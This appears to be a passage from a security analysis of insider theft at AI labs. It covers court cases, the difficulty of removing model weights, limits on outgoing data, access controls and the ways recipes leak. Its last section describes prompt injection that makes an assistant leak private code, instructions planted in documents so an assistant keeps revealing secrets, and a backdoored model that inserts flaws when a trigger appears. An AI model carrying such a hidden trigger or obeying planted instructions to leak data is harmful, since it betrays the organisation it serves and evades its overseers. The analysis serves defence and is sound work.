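On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (the start-up programme that had accepted Zhisuan) and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in these companies or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

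The State Department said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The indictment describes an agreement of 20 November 2023 in which Ding granted a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. The indictment and the denial could both be true if the money was never paid, since Google cut off Ding's access less than six weeks after the agreement, but neither side has offered that explanation.

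### Xuechen Li and xAI's source code

In August 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in federal court in California. xAI alleges that Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI stock and uploaded xAI's source code to a personal account shortly before he resigned. It also alleges that he tried to hide the copying and later admitted in a meeting that he had taken files.

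Early in September 2025, a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, within days of the complaint and before he had filed an answer. Such an order limits possible harm while a case goes on and doesn't decide whether the allegation is true. xAI later sued OpenAI as well.

If xAI is right, the upload could be more serious than the label "source code" suggests, because a lab's code overlaps with its data pipeline and training recipes, and the upload might contain parts of those too. A rival lab could also use such material quickly because it already has the chips, data and staff, whereas Zhisuan had much less of all three.

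### A recorder behind a television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, of hiding it there about two days earlier.

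According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, Alfozan had no permission to enter the room, but cameras allegedly recorded him near it several times. On 5 October they allegedly recorded him entering and checking behind the television. Security staff found a similar device in his bag later that day. Prosecutors also cite searches for meeting rooms and executives' locations, and questions to a chatbot about building and hiding recorders, from an account they link to his wife.

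Federal authorities arrested him on 9 October and charged him with using an electronic device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI has fired him. His lawyer denies any foreign plot, and the authorities haven't publicly shown that anyone else received a recording.

Alfozan was not a departing engineer, so his case is closer to Jizhong Chen's at Apple than to Ding's. The target was also unusual. Leaders in a meeting discuss which projects to fund, which results disappointed them and what they plan to release, often before anyone writes it down. A recorder could therefore capture know-how that an engineer would otherwise have to hear in person, without leaving a trace in the company's file logs.

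OpenAI said it had no indications "at this time" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That is somewhat reassuring about the weights, but it is an early statement about OpenAI's own investigation, and it doesn't mention research documents, training recipes or whatever the recorder picked up.

### Files about an unreleased device

The other OpenAI case is about hardware. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI told a federal court that a former employee had sent more than 100 confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. He had come to OpenAI from Apple and returned there after six months. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026), a blog post summarising both companies' filings, says the files included detailed images of the device, engineering and manufacturing data, supplier information,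 and reports on how to coat and seal components.

OpenAI says he sent some of the files just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, his last day. It also alleges that he later gave a presentation about the product to senior Apple managers, according to KSL's *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device*. Apple replied that by 12 October it had not been able to find any confidential OpenAI information. The court has made no findings on either claim. A presentation could have given Apple the important points without any of the files.

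OpenAI has accused a former employee of leaking information about its AI device to Apple. It made the accusation in a suit that Apple brought against it in July 2026, in which Apple alleges that former Apple employees at OpenAI downloaded confidential files and encouraged job applicants to bring Apple parts to interviews, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI, eski bir çalışanını yapay zeka cihazıyla ilgili bilgileri Apple'a sızdırmakla suçladı*. OpenAI denies Apple's allegations and argues that Apple hasn't identified any specific stolen secrets, according to The News International's *OpenAI vs. Apple*.

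This is the most conventional of the four cases, and it has little to do with the files belonging to an AI company. An engineer at a phone maker could have taken the same sorts of files 15 years ago, and the alleged timing, on the last day of work, matches CERT's pattern.

### The cases by asset

| Asset | Public case | What the person took or allegedly took | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | None found as of 20 October 2026 | | |
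| Source code | Li, xAI | Source code, sent to a personal account | Allegation in a civil suit |
| Training recipe | None on its own | Possibly included in xAI's code | |
| Data pipeline | None on its own | Possibly included in xAI's code | |
| Infrastructure designs | Ding, Google | More than 1,000 files, including designs for chips, networks and cluster software | Convicted of theft on seven counts, appeal pending |
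| Know-how and plans | Alfozan, OpenAI | Recordings of meetings; contents not public | Criminal charge |
| Device designs | Unnamed former employee, OpenAI | More than 100 files | Allegation in a court filing, which Apple disputes |

The empty rows for recipes and data pipelines are only weak evidence that neither was taken. A theft of code or documents may well have included either, and a company that sues has reason to be vague about its secrets. The empty row for weights is stronger evidence, because a weight file is a distinct object that a prosecutor would surely mention.

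### Why no leaver has been caught with weights

As of 20 October 2026, no public case seems to involve a departing engineer taking a frontier model's weights. Weights have leaked, but through outsiders who had been allowed to download them, as with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

With so few cases, the absence of weights is weak evidence that departing employees don't take them. Only three of the four cases involve someone who left: Ding, Li and the former OpenAI employee. If each theft by a departing employee had a one-in-five chance of including weights, the chance that none of three thefts did would be about 51% (0.8³). With a one-in-two chance, that figure would be 12.5%. The record therefore gives some reason to doubt that departing employees usually take weights, but it is compatible with their sometimes doing so. The calculation assumes that a theft of weights is as likely to become public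 as any other theft, which may be wrong.

One possible explanation is that the controls work. Labs have good reason to guard weights more closely than documents, and Ding's case offers a little support for this explanation. Google missed a year of his PDF uploads, but it noticed his December 2023 uploads within six days. The note-taking program he used to make the PDFs could not handle a terabyte of weights, and a system that detects a handful of files going to a personal account ought to detect a transfer thousands of times larger.

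But if controls were stopping engineers who tried to take weights, some of the failed attempts should have become public, because attempting to steal a trade secret is a crime in the United States. There seem to be no prosecutions of departing staff for such attempts. Companies may prefer to fire the person quietly, or the controls may deter people from trying, which an outsider can't distinguish from a lack of interest.

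The second explanation is that the departing staff weren't interested in weights. It fits the known cases best, because none of the three people had an obvious use for another company's weights. Ding wanted to sell a system for running large numbers of chips, so designs for one were worth more to him than a copy of Google's language model. Li, if the allegation is true, was going to a lab that had strong models of its own. The former OpenAI employee was returning to a company that makes devices.

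Engineers also tend to take what they have worked on, as CERT found, and they often regard it as partly theirs. Ding told Google's investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and Jizhong Chen at Apple spoke of insurance for his job prospects. These were convenient excuses for keeping documents and code, but hardly anyone could claim to need a model's weights as a work sample. Code and methods are also easier to use discreetly at a new job, because the employer may take them for experience, whereas colleagues would want to know where a finished model had come from.

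This explanation is much weaker for a recipient with plenty of chips but no good model. A government or company cut off from American AI services might well prefer weights to anything else, and might pay an insider for them. None of the known cases is like this, so we can't infer from them what such an insider would do.

The third explanation is that thefts of weights happen but remain secret. Past cases give some grounds for worry, because Google and OpenAI each learned of the files involved only after an outside event. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads, and found them only because he had appeared at a conference as the head of a rival company. OpenAI says it learned of its former employee's files through a forensic investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit, and it told the court more than four months after his last day.

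A lab that doesn't notice its weights being stolen may have less chance of discovering the theft later. Ding gave himself away because he needed investors. Someone who ran a stolen model on private servers for a small group of users would have no reason to advertise it, and its answers would look much like those a customer gets through an account.

A lab that did notice a theft might also keep quiet about it. OpenAI published a statement on the Alfozan case, but it did so in the week that the court unsealed the complaint, when the story was coming out anyway, so the statement doesn't show what OpenAI would do if no prosecutor were involved.

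Still, companies would struggle to keep several such thefts secret for years. Investigating one would involve security staff, lawyers, executives and probably the FBI, and AI companies' internal troubles often reach the press. Undiscovered thefts are a more plausible version of this explanation, because the companies would have nothing to keep secret.

Lack of interest is probably the main reason employees leaving for another job aren't known to have taken model weights, and the difficulty of moving the file makes weights even less tempting. The absence of known cases is much less reassuring about an insider working for someone who wants to run the model. That person would have the strongest motive to take weights and the least reason to draw attention to them later.

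## Why model weights are hard for one engineer to remove

Three things make it hard for an insider to take a frontier model's weights: the file is large, the lab keeps it on central servers, and few people can copy it. The file's size does little to prevent theft unless the lab also limits how fast data can leave and keeps track of every copy.

### Size on its own

Mistral Large 4's weights are 1.05 TB and would fill about a quarter of a 4 TB portable drive, which fits in a pocket. At a write speed of 1 GB a second, copying them would take about 18 minutes. Levandowski left a storage device attached to his laptop for about eight hours, long enough to copy the weights 27 times at that speed.

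An ordinary internet connection isn't much of an obstacle either. The time follows from the size of the file and the speed of the line:

transfer time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

A 1.05 TB file contains 8.4 trillion bits. A 1-gigabit-per-second line would send it in about 2.3 hours, and a 100-megabit-per-second line in about 23 hours. Real transfers run somewhat slower, but an engineer could still start one on a Friday evening and have the file before Monday.

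Companies also lose control of very large amounts of data by accident. An earlier RAND study of how to protect model weights (2024) cites a 2023 mistake that exposed 38 TB of Microsoft's confidential data to the public, about 36 times the size of Large 4's weights. The cause was an access token, a sort of digital pass, that opened far more than Microsoft intended. Exposed data isn't always downloaded, but the volume of data did not prevent the mistake.

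### When the lab meters outgoing data

The size of model weights helps protect them once a lab limits how much data can leave its network. If a lab allowed 10 GB a day out of the servers that hold its weights (an illustrative figure), copying Large 4 out would use the whole allowance for 105 days. RAND gives an example of a much tighter limit, 400 kB an hour, for a server on which researchers run their own code on the weights. At that rate, the copy would take about 300 years.

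| What leaves | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 GB a day | At 400 kB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 weights, one byte per parameter | 1.05 TB | 2.3 hours | 23 hours | 105 days | 300 years |
| Zhang's folder from Apple | 40 GB | 5 minutes | 53 minutes | 4 days | 11 years |
| Levandowski's main download | 9.7 GB | 78 seconds | 13 minutes | 23 hours | 2.8 years |
| A document | 50 kB | Under a millisecond | 4 milliseconds | Under a second | 7.5 minutes |

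The 10 GB daily limit would barely have slowed the older thefts. Levandowski's 14,000 files would have fit within one day's allowance. A 50 kB document could easily hold the main points of a training recipe, and a thief could send 200,000 documents of that size every day. A volume limit low enough to block such a document would also block email.

Even for weights, a limit on outgoing data mostly delays a theft, and the delay helps only if somebody is watching. Google noticed Ding's December 2023 uploads within six days. With a limit of 10 GB a day, a thief could remove about 6% of Large 4's weights in that time. But Google took 19 months to find his first uploads, long enough to remove the whole file five times at the same rate. With a limit of 400 kB an hour, a thief could remove about half a percent of it in 19 months.

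Compression can shrink a model's file, so RAND advises labs to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have 1 GB of output a month to use as they wish. One researcher would need almost 88 years to copy Large 4 that way. But RAND's example allows 50 accounts this quota, and together they could remove 600 GB a year, more than half of the file. The overall ceiling that RAND gives as an example in the same passage is far lower, at 1% of the weights' size per year. Unless the lab also caps the total, the quota is a good defence only against one engineer, and an attacker who has taken over many accounts could largely get around it.

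Limits on outgoing data are hardest to apply to the servers that answer customers. A service that sends 100 million answers a day, at 2 kB each, sends out 200 GB of text a day, which adds up to the size of Large 4's weights in a little over five days. For labs that want to withstand most state-backed hackers, RAND suggests capping everything that leaves a protected site, for example at 5% of the weights' size per year. For Large 4, that is about 144 MB a day, or 72,000 answers, so the service would need about 1,400 such sites or a much looser limit. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

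This may explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right, but about different kinds of server. RAND estimates that a person can't read more than about 100 bits a second. A limit of 400 kB an hour is about nine times that rate, so researchers who only look at text on a screen would hardly notice it, but a server with millions of customers has to send far more.

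### Anthropic's bandwidth limits

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it limits outgoing data to protect its weights. The announcement came with the release of Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections Anthropic designed for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was such a model and applied the protections as a precaution.

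Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists more than 100 new controls, including the limits on data leaving the secure computing environments where the weights are kept. Security systems can block traffic that looks like an attempt to remove the weights. Most of the other controls follow established practice at security-conscious companies, but Anthropic considered the limits more unusual and experimental. Anthropic said that setting them up also forced it to work out how data was flowing out of its systems, which helped it detect and respond to other problems. That seems plausible, since a lab can't set a sensible limit without knowing what normal traffic looks like.

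Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and expected to tighten them until an attacker who had already broken into its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before somebody noticed. It also said that it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world. Anthropic published no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't tell how close it was to its goal in May 2025 or whether it has met that goal since.

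The protection Anthropic promised under ASL-3 also left out the employees best placed to take the weights, those who had standing access to the systems that process weights or could request temporary access. It covered only "basic" insiders, meaning employees without such access. Anthropic still applied its controls to the employees it left out, but did not claim that the controls would stop them. When it announced the protections, it said that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

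### Keeping the weights on servers

A limit on outgoing data works only if the lab knows which machines hold the weights. RAND therefore treats central storage as a prerequisite for many other controls. Its five security levels are each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one below. From the second level up, a lab keeps weights only on servers, not on laptops or other local devices. It encrypts them, records every access in a log that nobody can edit, and either prevents stray copies or regularly searches its network for them.

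The rule against laptops blocks the route departing engineers have used most. Levandowski, Zhang and Ding all had the material on a work laptop before they moved it elsewhere. Photographing a screen worked well at TSMC but is impractical for weights. At two characters per byte and 5,000 characters per screen, copying Large 4 would take 420 million photographs.

An engineer also needs physical access to plug a pocket drive into the machine that holds the weights. Labs often rent space in guarded data centres, which most of their engineers never need to visit. Someone who stole a disk would still need the decryption key, which the lab keeps in a separate system.

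Encryption protects the weights less while the model is running, because the chips have to compute with unencrypted weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that labs should work towards confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that runs only approved code. In mid-2024, RAND judged that the technology was not yet ready for production use but was feasible in the near term.

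Weights can't simply sit in one vault, because a lab needs them in several places at once. RAND considers five environments:

- Training, which produces the weights and many checkpoints along the way.
- Research on trained models, such as fine-tuning them.
- Internal use by the lab's own staff.
- The public service, including any fine-tuning that customers do through it.
- On-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model by itself.

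A lab can give each of the first four a managed copy and still control all the copies. It does not have the same control over an on-premises deployment, because the other organisation has the files.

RAND's second security level is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. The whole development team may have access to the weights, and researchers may still copy them to another server. The controls address dishonest employees only at the third level, where employees can no longer make extra copies for themselves. Even authorised staff cannot read the files directly outside an isolated network. They can use software that the security team has checked and that returns little more than the model's answers, or run their own code on a server with metered output.

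Engineers who need to handle the weights freely would work on an isolated network, in a room that no phone or storage device can enter or leave. An engineer can't memorize a trillion numbers or copy them onto paper, but could easily leave the room with the idea behind a training recipe.

These arrangements would be a big change for many researchers. RAND notes that many current practices, including the use of popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, give full access to the weights. A lab that wanted to reach the third level would have to rebuild those tools or move their users into the isolated room.

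### How many people can copy the file

RAND's third level also lets at most 100 people run their own code on a server with metered output, 50 use the isolated network, and 20 copy the weights. The numbers are judgements. Some experts insisted that a lab couldn't secure its weights without limiting access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary, unjustified or impossible.

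Rodriguez and Harris report Nevo's argument for limiting how many people can access the weights. If 50 people can read the full weights and the lab is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is about 64%. With RAND's 20 copiers, it would be about 33%.

The result depends heavily on the 98%, which is Nevo's illustration rather than a measurement. At 99.9% confidence in each person, the chance of a leak among 50 people falls to about 5%. The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently and that a dishonest person would succeed. If three labs had each faced a 64% risk, the chance that none of them had lost its weights would be about 5%. No theft of weights by a frontier lab's own staff is publicly known, so either the labs face less risk than in the example or some thefts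 remain hidden. Each extra person with full access still adds some risk, and a lab can't measure how much.

Two-person approval changes the calculation, because one dishonest employee is no longer enough. With the same 50 people and the same 2% chance that any one of them is dishonest, the chance that at least two are is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹ ≈ 26%

The two would also have to find each other, and each would risk approaching a colleague who would report them. The real risk should therefore be well below 26%, at least from people who are knowingly dishonest.

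Under Anthropic's controls, an employee who needs access to the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A borrowed password, like the one Chen Wei-chieh used at TSMC, would not be enough. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, approve every full copy of the weights. It also recommends that at least two people approve any change to the code that guards the weights, since an engineer who could change it without approval might be able to bypass the other controls.

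The weak point is the second person, who may be honest but obliging or in a hurry. A colleague scanned Ding's badge for him while he was in China. An engineer who maintains the model will often have a good reason to request access, and someone who approves many such requests a week may not look closely at each one. Requiring approval still gives investigators a witness and a stated reason to compare with what the engineer did.

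Emergency access is another weakness. Experts told RAND that even companies with several layers of protection may give a few people, such as operations or legal staff, access to every encryption key for use in a crisis. Some of these people know little about computer security, which makes them attractive targets for an attacker. A lab would miss them if it counted only researchers among those with access.

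Far more people can use a model than can copy it. In April 2026, Anthropic received a tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it the day it received the tip. The contractors took no weights. Their key let them send questions and receive answers, so they lost access when Anthropic shut it off. With a copy of the weights, they could have kept using the model indefinitely.

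### Copies the lab doesn't control

Research teams are a likely source of stray copies of the weights. RAND warns of backups, temporary copies that a researcher forgot to delete, and checkpoints left over from training. The security team may not know about them. An old checkpoint may be much weaker than the finished model, but one from the last days of training could be nearly as good. Strict controls on the main copy don't protect these other copies, and an engineer on the research team is more likely than an outsider to know where they are.

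Partner clouds raise a different problem, because the people who run the machines work for another company. RAND's third level calls for machines that no other customer uses and a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the requirements of the fourth level. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including approval before a model is deployed, separation from other systems and protection against insiders. But it depends on each partner to apply those controls to the partner's own employees.

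Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out its safety commitments, promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds Anthropic uses, and that Anthropic probably can't keep such a promise. One possible reply is that cloud staff who can reach the weights count as the sophisticated insiders whom ASL-3 left out. That would make the commitment easier to keep but much narrower than it sounds.

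Weights are hardest to protect on customers' own servers, where the lab's logs, limits on outgoing data and checks on departing staff no longer apply. For its highest security level, RAND proposes a tamper-proof device that could run the model but never release the weights. RAND knew of no working example in 2024. Until labs have something like it, they have to rely on the customer's security and the contract.

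### LLaMA and Miqu

Two well-known leaks of language models came from people outside the labs who held copies. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files publicly on the message board 4chan. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version takes up 130 GB, about an eighth of the size of Large 4. A limit of 10 GB a day would have stretched the transfer to 13 days, but no limit on Meta's network could have prevented the leak, because Meta had sent the files out deliberately.

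In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. He blamed an early-access customer's employee for the leak and said that Mistral had distributed the model quite openly. RAND counts "at least one" irreversible leak of a model among the most capable of its time, "and arguably two". Miqu is presumably the arguable one, since Mensch played down its importance.

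In both cases the lab had chosen to let other organisations hold the weights, so the leaks are little evidence of how well Meta or Mistral guarded its own servers. They do show how quickly central storage stops protecting the weights once copies go elsewhere. An engineer leaving a customer could take the model even if the lab's security team had never heard of them. Mensch said the leaked Miqu copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company work out which customer received a particular copy. The company can't use it to delete copies that people have already downloaded.

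## How code, recipes and know-how leave

An engineer who can't get a terabyte of weights past a lab's limits may still be able to leave with the method that produced them. How hard that is depends on which part she takes. "Recipe" can mean at least four things: an idea, the settings that make it work, the code that carries it out, and the know-how to run and repair that code.

### Four layers of a recipe

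In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, a lab owned by Google's parent company, reported that most large language models were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on. The paper made that idea public, along with the main setting in the recipe, a ratio of about 20 fragments of text for every parameter. A lab that wanted to use the result also needed code to train a model on that much text across many chips, and staff who knew what to do when a run went wrong.

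An engineer can hardly avoid taking ideas with her when she leaves, because she can remember them without copying any files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of discovering that adding "let's think step by step" to a question can change how some language models answer it. The lab's logs may show that she opened the document describing the idea, but the rest of her team opened it too. Some ideas get out without an insider because the product reveals them. Once a company released models that reason at length before answering, competitors could notice the idea and work out how to imitate it.

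A settings file of 250 lines is about 10 kB, and photographing it at 50 lines a screen would take five pictures. Few people could recite the whole file, but an engineer who adjusts the settings every day would remember the dozen or so that differ from common practice and could look up ordinary values for the rest. If she emails the file to herself, the lab has a record of the transfer, but if she photographs it, the lab has a record only of her opening a file she uses for work.

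Working code is too long to memorize, and photographing it is slow. A 50,000-line pipeline would take 1,000 photographs, or nearly three hours at ten seconds each. Copying the files takes seconds. The repository's log will usually show the download, but engineers download code to their laptops all the time, so the entry looks ordinary. The log doesn't record the more revealing step, when the engineer later moves the code from the laptop to a personal account or device.

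A departing engineer can't leave her know-how behind. If she has learned from several troubled training runs when to restart from an earlier checkpoint and when to look for a faulty chip, she takes that judgement to her next job without leaving a record in any log.

| Layer | How much to carry | Can one person remember it? | Record of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | A sentence to a page | Yes | None beyond ordinary reading |
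| Settings | About 10 kB, or five photographs | The important ones, if she uses them often | A transfer if she copies the file, otherwise only that she opened it |
| Working code | About 2 MB for a training pipeline, or 1,000 photographs | Only its general structure | A download, which looks routine, and perhaps a later transfer |
| Know-how | Nothing | Yes, but only for the work she did | None |

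The sizes are illustrative, and real recipes vary a lot. Copies of the same material also accumulate in places with poorer logs than the main repository. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention notebooks on personal devices, email attachments, chat logs, abandoned code branches, and draft papers and grant applications.

### RAND's list of attack vectors

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for obtaining a lab's algorithmic insights without authorisation. The list covers insiders, since an employee who is allowed to read an insight still has no authority to pass it to an outsider. RAND's earlier study of model weights supplied 38 of the vectors, and the other six are new.

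| New vector | What happens |
|---|---|
| Risks from former employees | Someone who has left passes on files or knowledge, deliberately or not |
| Elicitation | Someone steers a friendly conversation so that an employee reveals more than she meant to |
| Shoulder surfing | Someone nearby reads a screen or a desk |
| Internal surveillance | Someone hides a microphone or camera inside the building |
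| External surveillance | Someone watches or listens from outside, for instance through a window |
| Staged data poisoning | Someone tampers with training data so that a model later leaks secrets when it meets a trigger |

Most of these methods work because an insight can be small enough to see, hear or remember. A hidden microphone might be all a thief needs to steal an idea, but it could help steal a lab's weights only as one step in a longer operation, such as learning a password.

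Former employees are the vector most relevant to departing engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that many of them may not realise that something they know is proprietary. Their example is an indictment that matches Linwei Ding's, which is slightly odd because Ding did the copying while he still worked at Google. A better example would be an engineer who moves to a competitor and describes her old team's data mixture in a planning meeting.

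Elicitation can also draw secrets from people who mean no harm. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and they may not know which details their employer would let them publish. At conferences and dinners, a stranger has plenty of reasons to ask technical questions. A job interview is probably an even better setting for elicitation, since the candidate wants to show what she knows and the interviewer has a legitimate reason to ask what she worked on and what went wrong.

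In a 2016 experiment on shoulder surfing, testers tried to collect sensitive information by eye at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and in about half of all attempts they succeeded in less than 15 minutes. Sensitive information in an ordinary office may be a customer list, which anyone can understand at a glance. A page of training settings would mean little to most visitors, but a lot to an engineer from another team.

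### What the experts' ratings can support

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker. The weakest class is roughly one person with limited security skills, a few days, up to $1,000 and no existing access to the company. The strongest is roughly 1,000 specialists with years to spend and up to $1 billion. Criminal gangs are in the third class, and so are dishonest employees, whose access makes up for their lack of money and skill.

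Ten of the 20 experts met in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part by correspondence. RAND sent out worksheets two weeks beforehand and later interviewed eight experts for about 45 minutes each. The experts answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible and whether a defence would help. RAND combined the answers, converted them to a five-point scale, and compared the scores for attackers with those for defences to see where the defences were too weak. In another chapter, RAND describes the experts as scoring directly from one to five, which is presumably shorthand for the same procedure.

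The experts rated several vectors as feasible even for the weakest attackers:

- passwords and access keys that somebody has left exposed
- systems that somebody has set up wrongly, so that outsiders can read them
- former employees
- social engineering, which means tricking staff into helping
- tampering with the shared software that labs build on.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these attacks succeed mainly because of defenders' mistakes, which seems plausible for exposed keys. They quote an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code submissions on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, contain unprotected secrets. At that rate, a lab whose engineers made 10,000 submissions a month would expose secrets in 55 of them. A careful lab should do better than GitHub's average, but it would need a much lower rate to bring that number near zero.

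The rating for former employees is harder to interpret. A combined yes-or-no score mostly measures how many experts thought an attack was possible, not how often it happens or how much the attacker learns. If 18 of the 20 experts said yes, the score would be high whether they thought the attack was trivial or barely possible. "Risks from former employees" also covers everything from a careless remark to a full copy of the code, so it would be surprising if many experts had called it infeasible.

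Readers can't check how close the votes were, because the appendix that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for the full scores is about compartmentalisation and has no scores. The choice of experts also mattered. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical security was necessary or worth the cost, while most from intelligence agencies thought it essential against foreign governments.

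The ratings are reasonable evidence that these routes exist and that a lab should think about them, but weak evidence of which routes departing engineers actually use. Court cases are better evidence of that, although they mostly cover routes that leave records.

### AI assistants as a way out

Theft-detection software usually monitors files. It may count downloads, look for a confidentiality label, or compare outgoing documents with protected ones. An AI assistant that can search a company's documents and code lets an employee get their contents without handling the files. If she asks what another team has learned about mixing training data, the assistant reads the relevant documents and gives her a newly written answer, which has no label and may share no sentences with its sources.

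*Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI*, a memo by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that handles such cases, describes how an employee could take trade secrets a little at a time by asking questions that each look harmless and assembling the answers later. An alert for bulk downloads would miss this.

An assistant helps a thief most with the idea and the settings, the layers that were already easy to carry. At 2 kB an answer, a 10 kB settings file takes five answers, which would be easy to overlook among the several hundred questions a busy researcher might ask in a month. The 2 MB pipeline takes 1,000 answers, which should stand out if anyone counts them.

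The more important change may be that engineers can find more. They have tended to take things they had worked on, partly because those were the files they knew about. An AI assistant may have permission to read more than its user does, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that it could then reveal code the user can't access directly. After years of generous permissions, employees may also have access to thousands of documents they would never have found by browsing. Quinn Emanuel says an assistant with too much access is like an expert accomplice. An engineer on the data team could use an assistant to collect the training team's recipe as well as her own.

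So far there is more evidence that employees could steal secrets by questioning a company's AI assistant than that they do. In 2025 researchers described a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, that let an attacker extract code and access keys from a victim's private repositories. The attack used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read. It shows that an assistant can leak private code, but the attacker was an outsider. A memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel cites no case of an employee doing this. The memo is also advertising to potential clients, so the firm has an interest in making the risk sound urgent.

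Many AI assistants also keep a history of a user's projects and questions, and some let the user export it to another account. A departing engineer could take a summary of months of work that way, including problems she had forgotten about. The export might be small and contain no original files, yet record part of her know-how, such as which experiments failed and what she tried next.

Using an AI assistant leaves records, though not necessarily where security teams usually look. Quinn Emanuel recommends checking the assistant's logs, browser history, clipboard logs and network traffic to AI services. If the logs include the questions, they can reveal more than a record of opened files, because asking which data mixtures failed shows what an engineer was after, while opening a design document doesn't show which part she wanted. Investigators still have to notice when 20 questions that look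 harmless individually add up to a recipe. If the engineer used a personal account, the AI company may hold the evidence, and she may be able to delete it.

A departing employee might also leave behind a way to keep extracting information. Quinn Emanuel warns that an employee could plant instructions in documents that the company's AI assistant reads, so that it goes on revealing secrets after her access has ended. Staged data poisoning is a more elaborate version that tampers with the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that security staff at frontier AI companies worry about this, and cite an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to insert security flaws into code when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can hide a trigger, but stealing a recipe this way would require more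 than that. Photographing or memorising a secret would be less work for an engineer.

### When a recipe is harder to carry than it looks

The size of a large engineering system makes it hard to steal through memory, conversation or photographs. Size matters much less when someone copies files, because 10 kB and 2 MB both take almost no time to copy.

Stolen code can also be hard to use because it rarely works alone. A training program may call the lab's own software libraries, require data in a particular format, and rely on a system that restarts jobs when chips fail. An engineer who copied one repository could find at her next job that much of what it needs was in other repositories. She could rewrite the missing parts if she understood them, so how useful the copy is depends partly on what she knows.

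The case for taking know-how seriously goes back to studies of scientists trying to copy each other's work. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins visited many laboratories that wanted to build a new kind of gas laser, first made in Quebec, and traced who had learned what from whom. He later reported that no scientist had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all had help from someone who had built one. Contact with a go-between who only understood the laser wasn't enough. Even with a good informant, the learner usually needed long contact, and some never succeeded.

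Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* describes a detail missing from the written sources on building a laser. The laser needed a large capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, wired to an electrode at the top. The circuit diagram was correct but didn't show how long the wire could be, so someone working from it would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a wire up to the electrode. The wire would then be too long, and its inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current) would be too high for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

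Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat a set of Russian measurements of sapphire, and Collins (2001) attributed part of the delay to the tacit knowledge needed to make them.

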